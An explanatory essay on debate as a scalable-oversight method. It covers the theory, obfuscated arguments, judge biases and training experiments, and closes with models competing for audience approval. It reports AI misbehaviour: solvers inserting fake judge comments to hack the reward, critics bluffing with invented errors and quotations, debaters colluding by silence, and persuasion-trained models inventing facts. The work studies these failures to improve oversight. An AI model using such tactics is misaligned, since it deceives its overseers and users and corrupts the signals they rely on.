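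## Why should two AIs arguing against each other help a judge?

A judge in red-teaming can usually recognise a harmful answer by reading it. Answers such as long proofs or large changes to a program are harder to judge, so training on the judge's verdicts may reward answers that only look right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second AI system that gains whenever the first one loses, which gives it a reason to point out the first one's mistakes.

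### The rules of the game

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive the same question. Each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides who gave the most true and useful information. If Alice wins with probability p, her payoff is p and Bob's is 1 − p, so the game is constant-sum. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that learns by self-play. After training, developers can use the model's answers without running a debate.

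Irving and colleagues give the example of someone who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either fact, but each debater had a reason to mention the fact that hurt the other's case. The debate ends when one side has no reply left that would change the judge's mind.

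The proposal rests on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Unlike opposing lawyers, they choose what to argue for and may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

The judge wants the truth, but she has no payoff in the game. Her verdict sets the debaters' payoffs. If she always sided with whoever spoke longest, the game would still be constant-sum, but the debaters would learn to be long-winded. Opposed payoffs are therefore not enough to make debate work. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count a set of rules as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

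### How a long argument shrinks to one step

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The rules require her to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The second number should be two, so Bob picks that half. Alice then has to divide those three, and says two are from 8 to 11 and one is from 12 to 15. Bob picks 8 to 11, which has only one. Alice says there is one prime in the pair (8, 9) and one in the pair (10, 11). Bob picks the first pair, and Alice has to claim that either 8 or 9 is prime. Whichever she names, the judge can check it and see that she is wrong.

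Getting from 16 numbers to one took four halvings. A range of about a billion numbers would take 30, and the judge would still only check some additions and test a single number. A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument, and Bob's choices determine which one.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to describe what this could achieve. Let H be the judge's decision procedure, which outputs 1 if she sides with Alice on question q. Alice can force a win if

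$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1.$$

The question is whether Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. With enough rounds, questions of this form include everything in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. A judge who checks a single model's answer without an opponent can handle only the class NP, which most researchers believe is much smaller.

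The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is an efficient algorithm that follows its procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

They also tried a simple version with images of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. In the debates, the honest side won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer. Both debaters used a search algorithm and had full access to the judge, so the experiment tested the game rather than training.

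*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of a debate the judge has to read. In its method, Alice writes out every step of the computation that would decide the debate, and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the two inputs to that step and its result. For a computation with m steps, this is at most log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. No method can do much better in general, because a question whose answer depends on all of its n bits requires the judge to read at least log₂ n bits. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty step.

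### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, including overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest estimate looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time, so a debater who cares only about winning should exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters on how much probability they had given to the truth, which heavily penalizes the exaggerator in the rare cases when the claim is false.

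They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that standard tests show is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but if she could reliably tell which, she could find the factors by repeated halving. The method that exposed the miscounted primes fails here because the honest debater doesn't know which half to pick.

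If an honest debater can't locate the flaw in a long argument, she can only say that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases, because almost every step of the flawed argument is also right. If one step in a million is wrong, a random check has a one in a million chance of finding it.

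Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA-2048 example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that errors in a proof of the primality test would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They still took the problem seriously because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to distinguish those arguments from honest ones. A debater can build such an argument by repeatedly relying on plausible subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about even odds of being true if it is wrong.

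The debaters' payoffs are still exactly opposed here, so the honest debater has every reason to expose the flaw, but it can't. The minimax theorem still applies to the strategies the debaters can compute, but an honest strategy may no longer guarantee a win. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can essentially only establish claims they could verify with that power, and they called their own earlier hopes "overly optimistic".

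*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making a debater write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. This gives up much of the effort saved by following a single line of argument.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate still narrows the dispute, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks up the argument and chooses which part to examine, while Bob, the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities.

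1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the main claim is true. Alice earns a small initial reward that is larger, on average, the more closely Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
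4. The rules compare Bob's earlier estimate for the claim with the probability that his new estimates imply. If Alice predicted the direction of the difference, she gains in proportion to its size and Bob loses the same amount. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses and Bob gains.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim as the claim.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true, and her verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

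If Bob gives the last subclaim a 70% chance of being true, Alice says this is too low, and the judge finds it true, Alice gains 0.3 and Bob loses 0.3. If the judge finds it false, Alice loses 0.7 and Bob gains 0.7.

Now suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the probability that all ten are true is zero, which matches Bob's view that the main claim is false. If Alice says Bob underestimated a subclaim and the judge decides it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Bob has resisted the obfuscated argument without finding its flaw, because Alice cannot gain on average by challenging his estimates.

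The same estimates cause trouble for an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, Bob is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. To compensate, the rules make the rewards larger in each successive round, so that an honest Alice's later gains outweigh her earlier losses. The increase needed depends on how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a chance of at most ε of changing,

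$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \;\le\; \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ = 4 even if there are hundreds of studies.

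Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Developers may need roughly ρ^d debates before they get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and 100,000 for ρ = 10.

The main guarantee is that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at every equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob then gives his best reply. It requires that, for almost all questions, Alice can find a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it. Bob must also have more computing power than Alice. The bound on his computation grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the number of subclaims has to stay small. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice can still be wrong on some. The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in the main theorem that came from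 its definition of stability, and the 2026 version corrects it.

If a true claim has only fragile arguments, Alice loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error because their protocol cannot distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. This seriously limits the protocol's use in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof, but they suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with proofs that a computer can check.

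*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice says whether each subclaim is true, and Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure.

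Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when at most half do. She must have misrepresented at least a quarter of the papers she counts in favour, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of those. If the argument has three levels like this, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false statement at the bottom, and repeating the debate about 300 times gives him a 99% chance of exposing her. If she says that only 50 out of 99 papers support her, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, because a single error could reverse the conclusion.

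In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, not just on average. Bob also no longer needs to know which subclaims are false. He works more like an auditor checking a random sample of receipts.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better for a given argument if it can only ask human judges questions and has no other information about how they decide. A long argument that depends on every step therefore still takes a lot of work to check under any such protocol, and better rewards alone cannot fix this.

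### When judges make the same mistakes

The theorems above also assume that the judge's final answers are right. Averaging many verdicts can reduce random errors but doesn't remove errors that most people share. Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore requires a debate procedure to stay safe even where human answers are systematically wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that even a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns.

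In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily debaters can sway human judges. They had language models debate detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points).

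This probably overstates the effect of an ordinary slanted speech, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also told the debaters which styles to use, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce those styles. But the payoffs would encourage them, because a style that wins votes for either side is worth using whether a debater is right or wrong. The judge gains nothing if both sides adopt it.

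The participants picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking first seems to have helped, but some of the difference may come from the stories themselves, because the experiment used only four and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Irving and colleagues had suggested holding two debates on each question with the order reversed, which would help to separate the effect of speaking order from that of the story.

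Detective stories are also very different from the technical questions developers would most need debate for. But in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues raise the same general concern, that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in methods meant to oversee more capable AI systems.

### Do opposite rewards make opposed players?

All these guarantees assume that the debaters care only about the rewards the designers gave them. Suppose each debater also values some other outcome, Ψ, with weight λ. If both value the same outcome, their payoffs are

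$$U_{\text{Alice}}=p+\lambda\Psi, \qquad U_{\text{Bob}}=1-p+\lambda\Psi, \qquad U_{\text{Alice}}+U_{\text{Bob}}=1+2\lambda\Psi.$$

The debaters' total payoff is no longer constant if their statements can affect Ψ. The payoffs split into a common-interest part, in which each debater receives ½ + λΨ, and a zero-sum part, in which Alice receives p − ½ and Bob receives ½ − p. The designers' reward covers the competition over p but leaves out the shared interest in Ψ.

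Suppose Bob notices a flaw in Alice's argument. Pointing it out would raise his chance of winning from 50% to 70%, but would also prevent an outcome that both debaters value at 0.3, where a win is worth 1. Bob expects 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if he stays silent and 0.7 if he speaks, so he stays silent, even without a secret agreement with Alice. If the shared outcome were worth only 0.1, silence would give him 0.6 and he would speak. The contest therefore protects the judge only when a debater gains more by exposing a flaw than he loses by giving up the shared outcome.

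If one debater valued Ψ exactly as much as the other disliked it, the total would again be constant. But copies of one model are likely to share any aims they acquired in training, so using the same model for both debaters makes a shared interest more likely. Whether trained models have such aims is a separate empirical question.

Training debaters to win should discourage them from staying silent about a flaw, because a debater that exposes the flaw wins more often. But it gives them no reason to make choices that serve a shared aim without changing who wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, honest debaters can still be free to choose which true things they say and how they say them.

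Irving and colleagues argue that remembering past debates doesn't change the best way to play, because the debaters cannot both gain from cooperating over a series of zero-sum games. If the debaters share an interest in Ψ, they can both gain from cooperating, so repeated debates could make that interest more important.

Irving and colleagues also considered making the game general-sum by rewarding both debaters when both are honest. They rejected the idea because the designers have no independent measure of honesty, so the debaters could tell lies that fit together and both collect the reward.

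Later work has reconsidered cooperative designs. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* finds cases where an adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge, and defines a cooperative version. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method based on mediation. The collusion objection applies to any design in which the models share a reward that depends on the judge's approval, because they all then benefit from any mistake she makes that raises the reward.

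## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Early experiments mostly tested whether a debate helps the judge who reads it, without training the debaters to win. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design, in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and can show the judge certified quotes from it. Debate is usually compared with a single adviser, who argues equally often for the right answer and for a wrong one. Some experiments gave promising results, but an early attempt to train models as debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. Both training projects assigned the debaters their sides, so a model often had to defend a wrong answer, which Irving and colleagues had wanted to avoid in their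 original proposal.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) describes a larger experiment in which the model chooses its own answer. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems similar to those in a difficult American school competition. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the judge is a model. Here it was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge got about 67% of the problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the experiment imitates the supervision of a system more capable than its overseer.

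The policy plays two roles under different prompts. It writes a solution as the solver, then reads that solution and writes a short critique as the critic. The judge reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct, repeating this eight times. The solver's payoff, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic's payoff is 1 − r, so the game is constant-sum.

In a post accompanying the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic exists to make the training reward more accurate.

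Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other training rewards, the judge's verdict without a critic and a check against the true answer. The second shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve. In the main comparison, the runs with a judge used true answers only to measure progress.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict, with critic | 74.7% |
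| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by about 2 percentage points, or 45% of the gap between the runs with the judge alone and the run with true answers. The figures come from three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability above 99% that the critic raised the peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident because several attempts at the same problem are not independent evidence.

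The larger difference appeared after the peak. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, a clear case of reward hacking. The solver learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic who could find no flaws. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

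With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters for tasks without known answers, where developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

Slower training may explain some of this stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so the comparison cannot separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

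They also checked for cycling, where the solver and critic keep adapting to each other without getting better overall, as can happen in preference games. They matched solvers and critics from different stages of training and found no clear cycling. The solver kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%.

### When the reward overrides the instructions

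The critic's usual prompt instructed it to be an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. Another version instructed it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that the solution was correct. By the end of training, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts. It rarely conceded, and it either pointed to steps the solver had skipped or nitpicked the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex.

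The payoffs explain why. If a solution is correct and all eight verdicts would favour the solver, a critic that confirms the solution gets 0. A critic that invents an objection gets 0.125 if it sways one verdict and 0 if it sways none. A false objection can therefore raise the critic's payoff but can't lower it. The payoff rewards honesty only when the solution is wrong. If the solver is right about 75% of the time, the critic has an incentive to get a correct answer rejected in about three debates out of four.

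Two debates from the experiment show that this incentive can produce both valid and invalid objections. In one, the solver had to minimise an expression and assumed a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out that it could not, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. In the other, the solver gave a complete and correct solution to a logarithm problem. The critic said the solution contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

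Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues a case as strongly as possible, whatever the truth, and they expect real flaws to make the best arguments. But the critics fell short of this ideal by using bold type and capitals and demanding that the judge reject the solution because of some "catastrophic" flaw.

The reward can also override a harmful instruction. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to hide a subtle mistake in its work and give a wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as before, with or without a critic. Apparently, the solver could win more easily by solving the problem correctly than by defending a mistake.

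When the critic was told to mislead the judge, training did not correct it in the same way. In runs with a weaker judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training because the judge kept accepting them. The solver's accuracy still improved. Kenton and colleagues call these tests mild, since an aim acquired in training could be harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

### When the critic beats the judge

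In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike, the solver gets a reward of about 0 for both and can no longer learn which is better, just as when an adversary builds unsolvable mazes.

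Opposed payoffs do not prevent this, and Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized critics for going over. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy did not fall. One drawback of the limit is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

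A weaker judge made the critic less honest. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the solution and false claims that the solver had misread the problem. The judge's verdicts were still more reliable than with no critic.

Letting the solver reply to the critique brought the other judges' accuracy back up, close to the level the ordinary judge had reached with a critique alone. Adding a reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. The solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations in its replies.

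Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver again became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse instead of holding steady as they had in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

The two experiments differed in several ways. Wells and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of the problems in their easier dataset. They also limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), which Kenton and colleagues see as an artificial way to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, and trained all of the models' parameters. Their word limits probably also mattered, since their critics exploited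 the judge when there were no limits. Neither group varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them explains the different results.

A solver can improve even as the judge's verdicts get worse. Suppose a harsh critic gets 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones rejected. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct solutions. The solver stops learning only when the critic gets correct and wrong solutions rejected equally often.

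More elaborate rules may not fix the incentives. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test prover-estimator debate on reasoning tasks with long texts. They report misaligned incentives, even though they took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Would a less combative critic do as well?

Kenton and colleagues tried several alternatives to their main design. In preliminary runs, allowing draws gave results similar to or worse than training with no critic. This is weak evidence about cooperative rewards, because a draw that gives each side half a point leaves the game constant-sum. A ready-made critic that did not learn during training was no better, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

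Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found little benefit from a stronger critic in a 2026 experiment. The group imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. The main tests used 28 questions involving programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this drop, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

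These findings may be compatible. Selecting from a fixed set of answers cannot show what a model learns from one problem and applies to the next. Kenton and colleagues found that gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than gains from training on true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are less specific to each problem than mathematical skills are. A solver trained for long enough could therefore learn tricks that work against a fixed critic on every problem. Arcadia Alignment also says that its selection may have been too weak to show the benefit of a better critic.

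Kenton and colleagues tested a contest in which neither solver could point out the other's mistakes. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The payoffs were as opposed as in debate, but reward hacking began sooner than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. The judge chose between solutions for reasons other than correctness. In AdvGame, the red-teaming system, comparing answers in pairs had helped, so the value of pairwise judging seems to depend on the task.

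Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether or not that favoured the solver. This reward matches what the designers want from the judge, much like rewarding a feedback model for improving an answer. The critic learned slowly, but when the researchers instead rewarded it for giving a correct verdict of its own, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. The difficulty was therefore in persuading the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

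The solver stayed fixed while the critic learned, so this was not a direct comparison with debate. Rewarding a critic for the true verdict also requires known answers, and developers who have those can reward the solver for correct answers without a judge. The constant-sum reward is more practical in this respect because it needs only the judge's verdict.

### Do debates help people judge?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no special training in debate. They argued for opposite statements about a scientific or technological subject, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. Before and after reading the arguments, participants chose the statement they thought was true. In each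 condition, about half of them began with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the debate and voting rows were statistically significant, but the result for questions on a related point was not clearly better than guessing. The voting figures come from combining participants' answers after the experiment. Discussion among the judges produced no improvement beyond what they had gained from the debate.

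The advantage over a single adviser is less certain than the improvement within the debate group. People in the debate condition started 10 percentage points lower than those with a single adviser and finished only 9 points higher. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of all judgments.

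The results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not statistically significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges already knew many of the facts, so the debates gave them little new information. If so, the results are better evidence about debates over familiar facts than about debates over problems that are too hard for the judge.

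### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict whether a critic will help. A stronger model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic decides for itself whether to agree with the solution. A weaker judge, which can see both the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defends its solution without a critic.

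The score in the table below averages how well the judge does on right solutions and how well it does on wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
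| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the top three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 but was still clear.

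Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Judges in the bottom two rows often just summarised those statements. Both conditions held in the top three pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. Five pairings is also a small sample. In June 2026 the same researchers added mathematics problems, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the gains appear once the judge is above a certain level of capability.

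Extra compute does not seem to explain the gains. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second solver that defended its own solution did not produce the same gains. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a reply also did not help the ordinary judge, but it did help the weakened judge, perhaps because that judge's critic bluffed so often.

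### What the contest improves

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic helped mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues argue that wrong approvals do more damage in training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the solver to repeat it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. This supports using a critic that leans towards attacking solutions, even unfairly, as long as correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones.

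Training the critic to win pushes against that limit. Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics, which mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues did train theirs, which often objected to correct ones. A critic that passes a test before training may therefore become less useful as it learns to persuade. Developers could detect this by regularly testing the judge on problems with known answers, and could also limit how much the critic can say.

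The evidence that debate training improves a solver comes mainly from mathematics, where a judge can often check an objection step by step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to spot in subjective tasks. These are among the tasks that most need a better reward. The contest also gave the critic no lasting reason to be honest, and because the solver and critic share the same weights, the model that developers would deploy has practised both roles.

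## Do people gain when AI models compete for their approval?

Companies that sell AI models compete for approval, as debaters do, but their customers, unlike a debate's judges, have to live with their choice. Each customer one company wins is one its rival doesn't get, so the companies' interests are partly opposed. Whether customers gain from this competition depends on what a company has to do to win them.

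### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source.

For each source, a single model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different character descriptions, then chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one fine-tuned the model on the version that the majority preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

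A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts against their sources. It counted a text as disinformation if the text contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. It counted a sales pitch as misrepresentation if the pitch involved conduct that US consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive. El and Zou checked 20 verdicts of each type by hand and agreed with 16 to 18 of each 20.

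Their summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first number in each pair is a lead over an even split in percentage points, so the 6.3% increase in sales means the audience chose the trained model's sales pitch over the original model's in 56.3% of contests. The second number is a relative increase, so "14.0% more" means deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% of the total to 2.60%.

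Only the social media pair comes from a single training run. The table gives matching figures for the text feedback method.

| Task and problem measured | Model | Win rate against original model | Problem rate before training | Problem rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
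| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The problems usually grew with training, but they were loosely linked to winning. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more often, while Llama's posts won more often with fewer invented numbers. El and Zou did not train a model on randomly chosen versions, so some of the change may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's preferences.

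They repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful even when it is told to be truthful, but weaker evidence about how often this happens or how large the effect is.

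### What the audience could not check

The simulated people saw the two texts but not the source. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. The simulated people could not tell such details from real ones, so a model could win votes by inventing details without risking votes if they were false.

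Both texts also described the same product, candidate or event, so customers who believed they were choosing between two products could not get a better one through their choice. The model could improve only its presentation, whereas a company in a real market can also win by improving its product.

El and Zou tested one of the trained models on 38 people, who compared its descriptions of 49 products with the original model's. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is close to the simulated result. They could not check the descriptions either. El and Zou note that real users may have outside knowledge and punish invented claims.

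Even a small chance of being caught could remove a seller's incentive to invent details. Suppose an invented detail raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 56% if the buyer doesn't notice it is false, but loses the sale if the buyer does. Inventing it improves the seller's overall chance of a sale only if buyers notice less than about 11% of the time.

Models that deceive more do not always win more, either. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models competed in simulated bidding and deceived by default. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive without raising its win rate.

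### When the providers' biases cancel

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which competition helps the user. In one version of the paper's setup, several companies each release an AI model whose behaviour is then fixed. The user learns how each model behaves, picks the one that serves her best on average, and acts on its advice. Each company cares about what she does, regardless of whose model she used.

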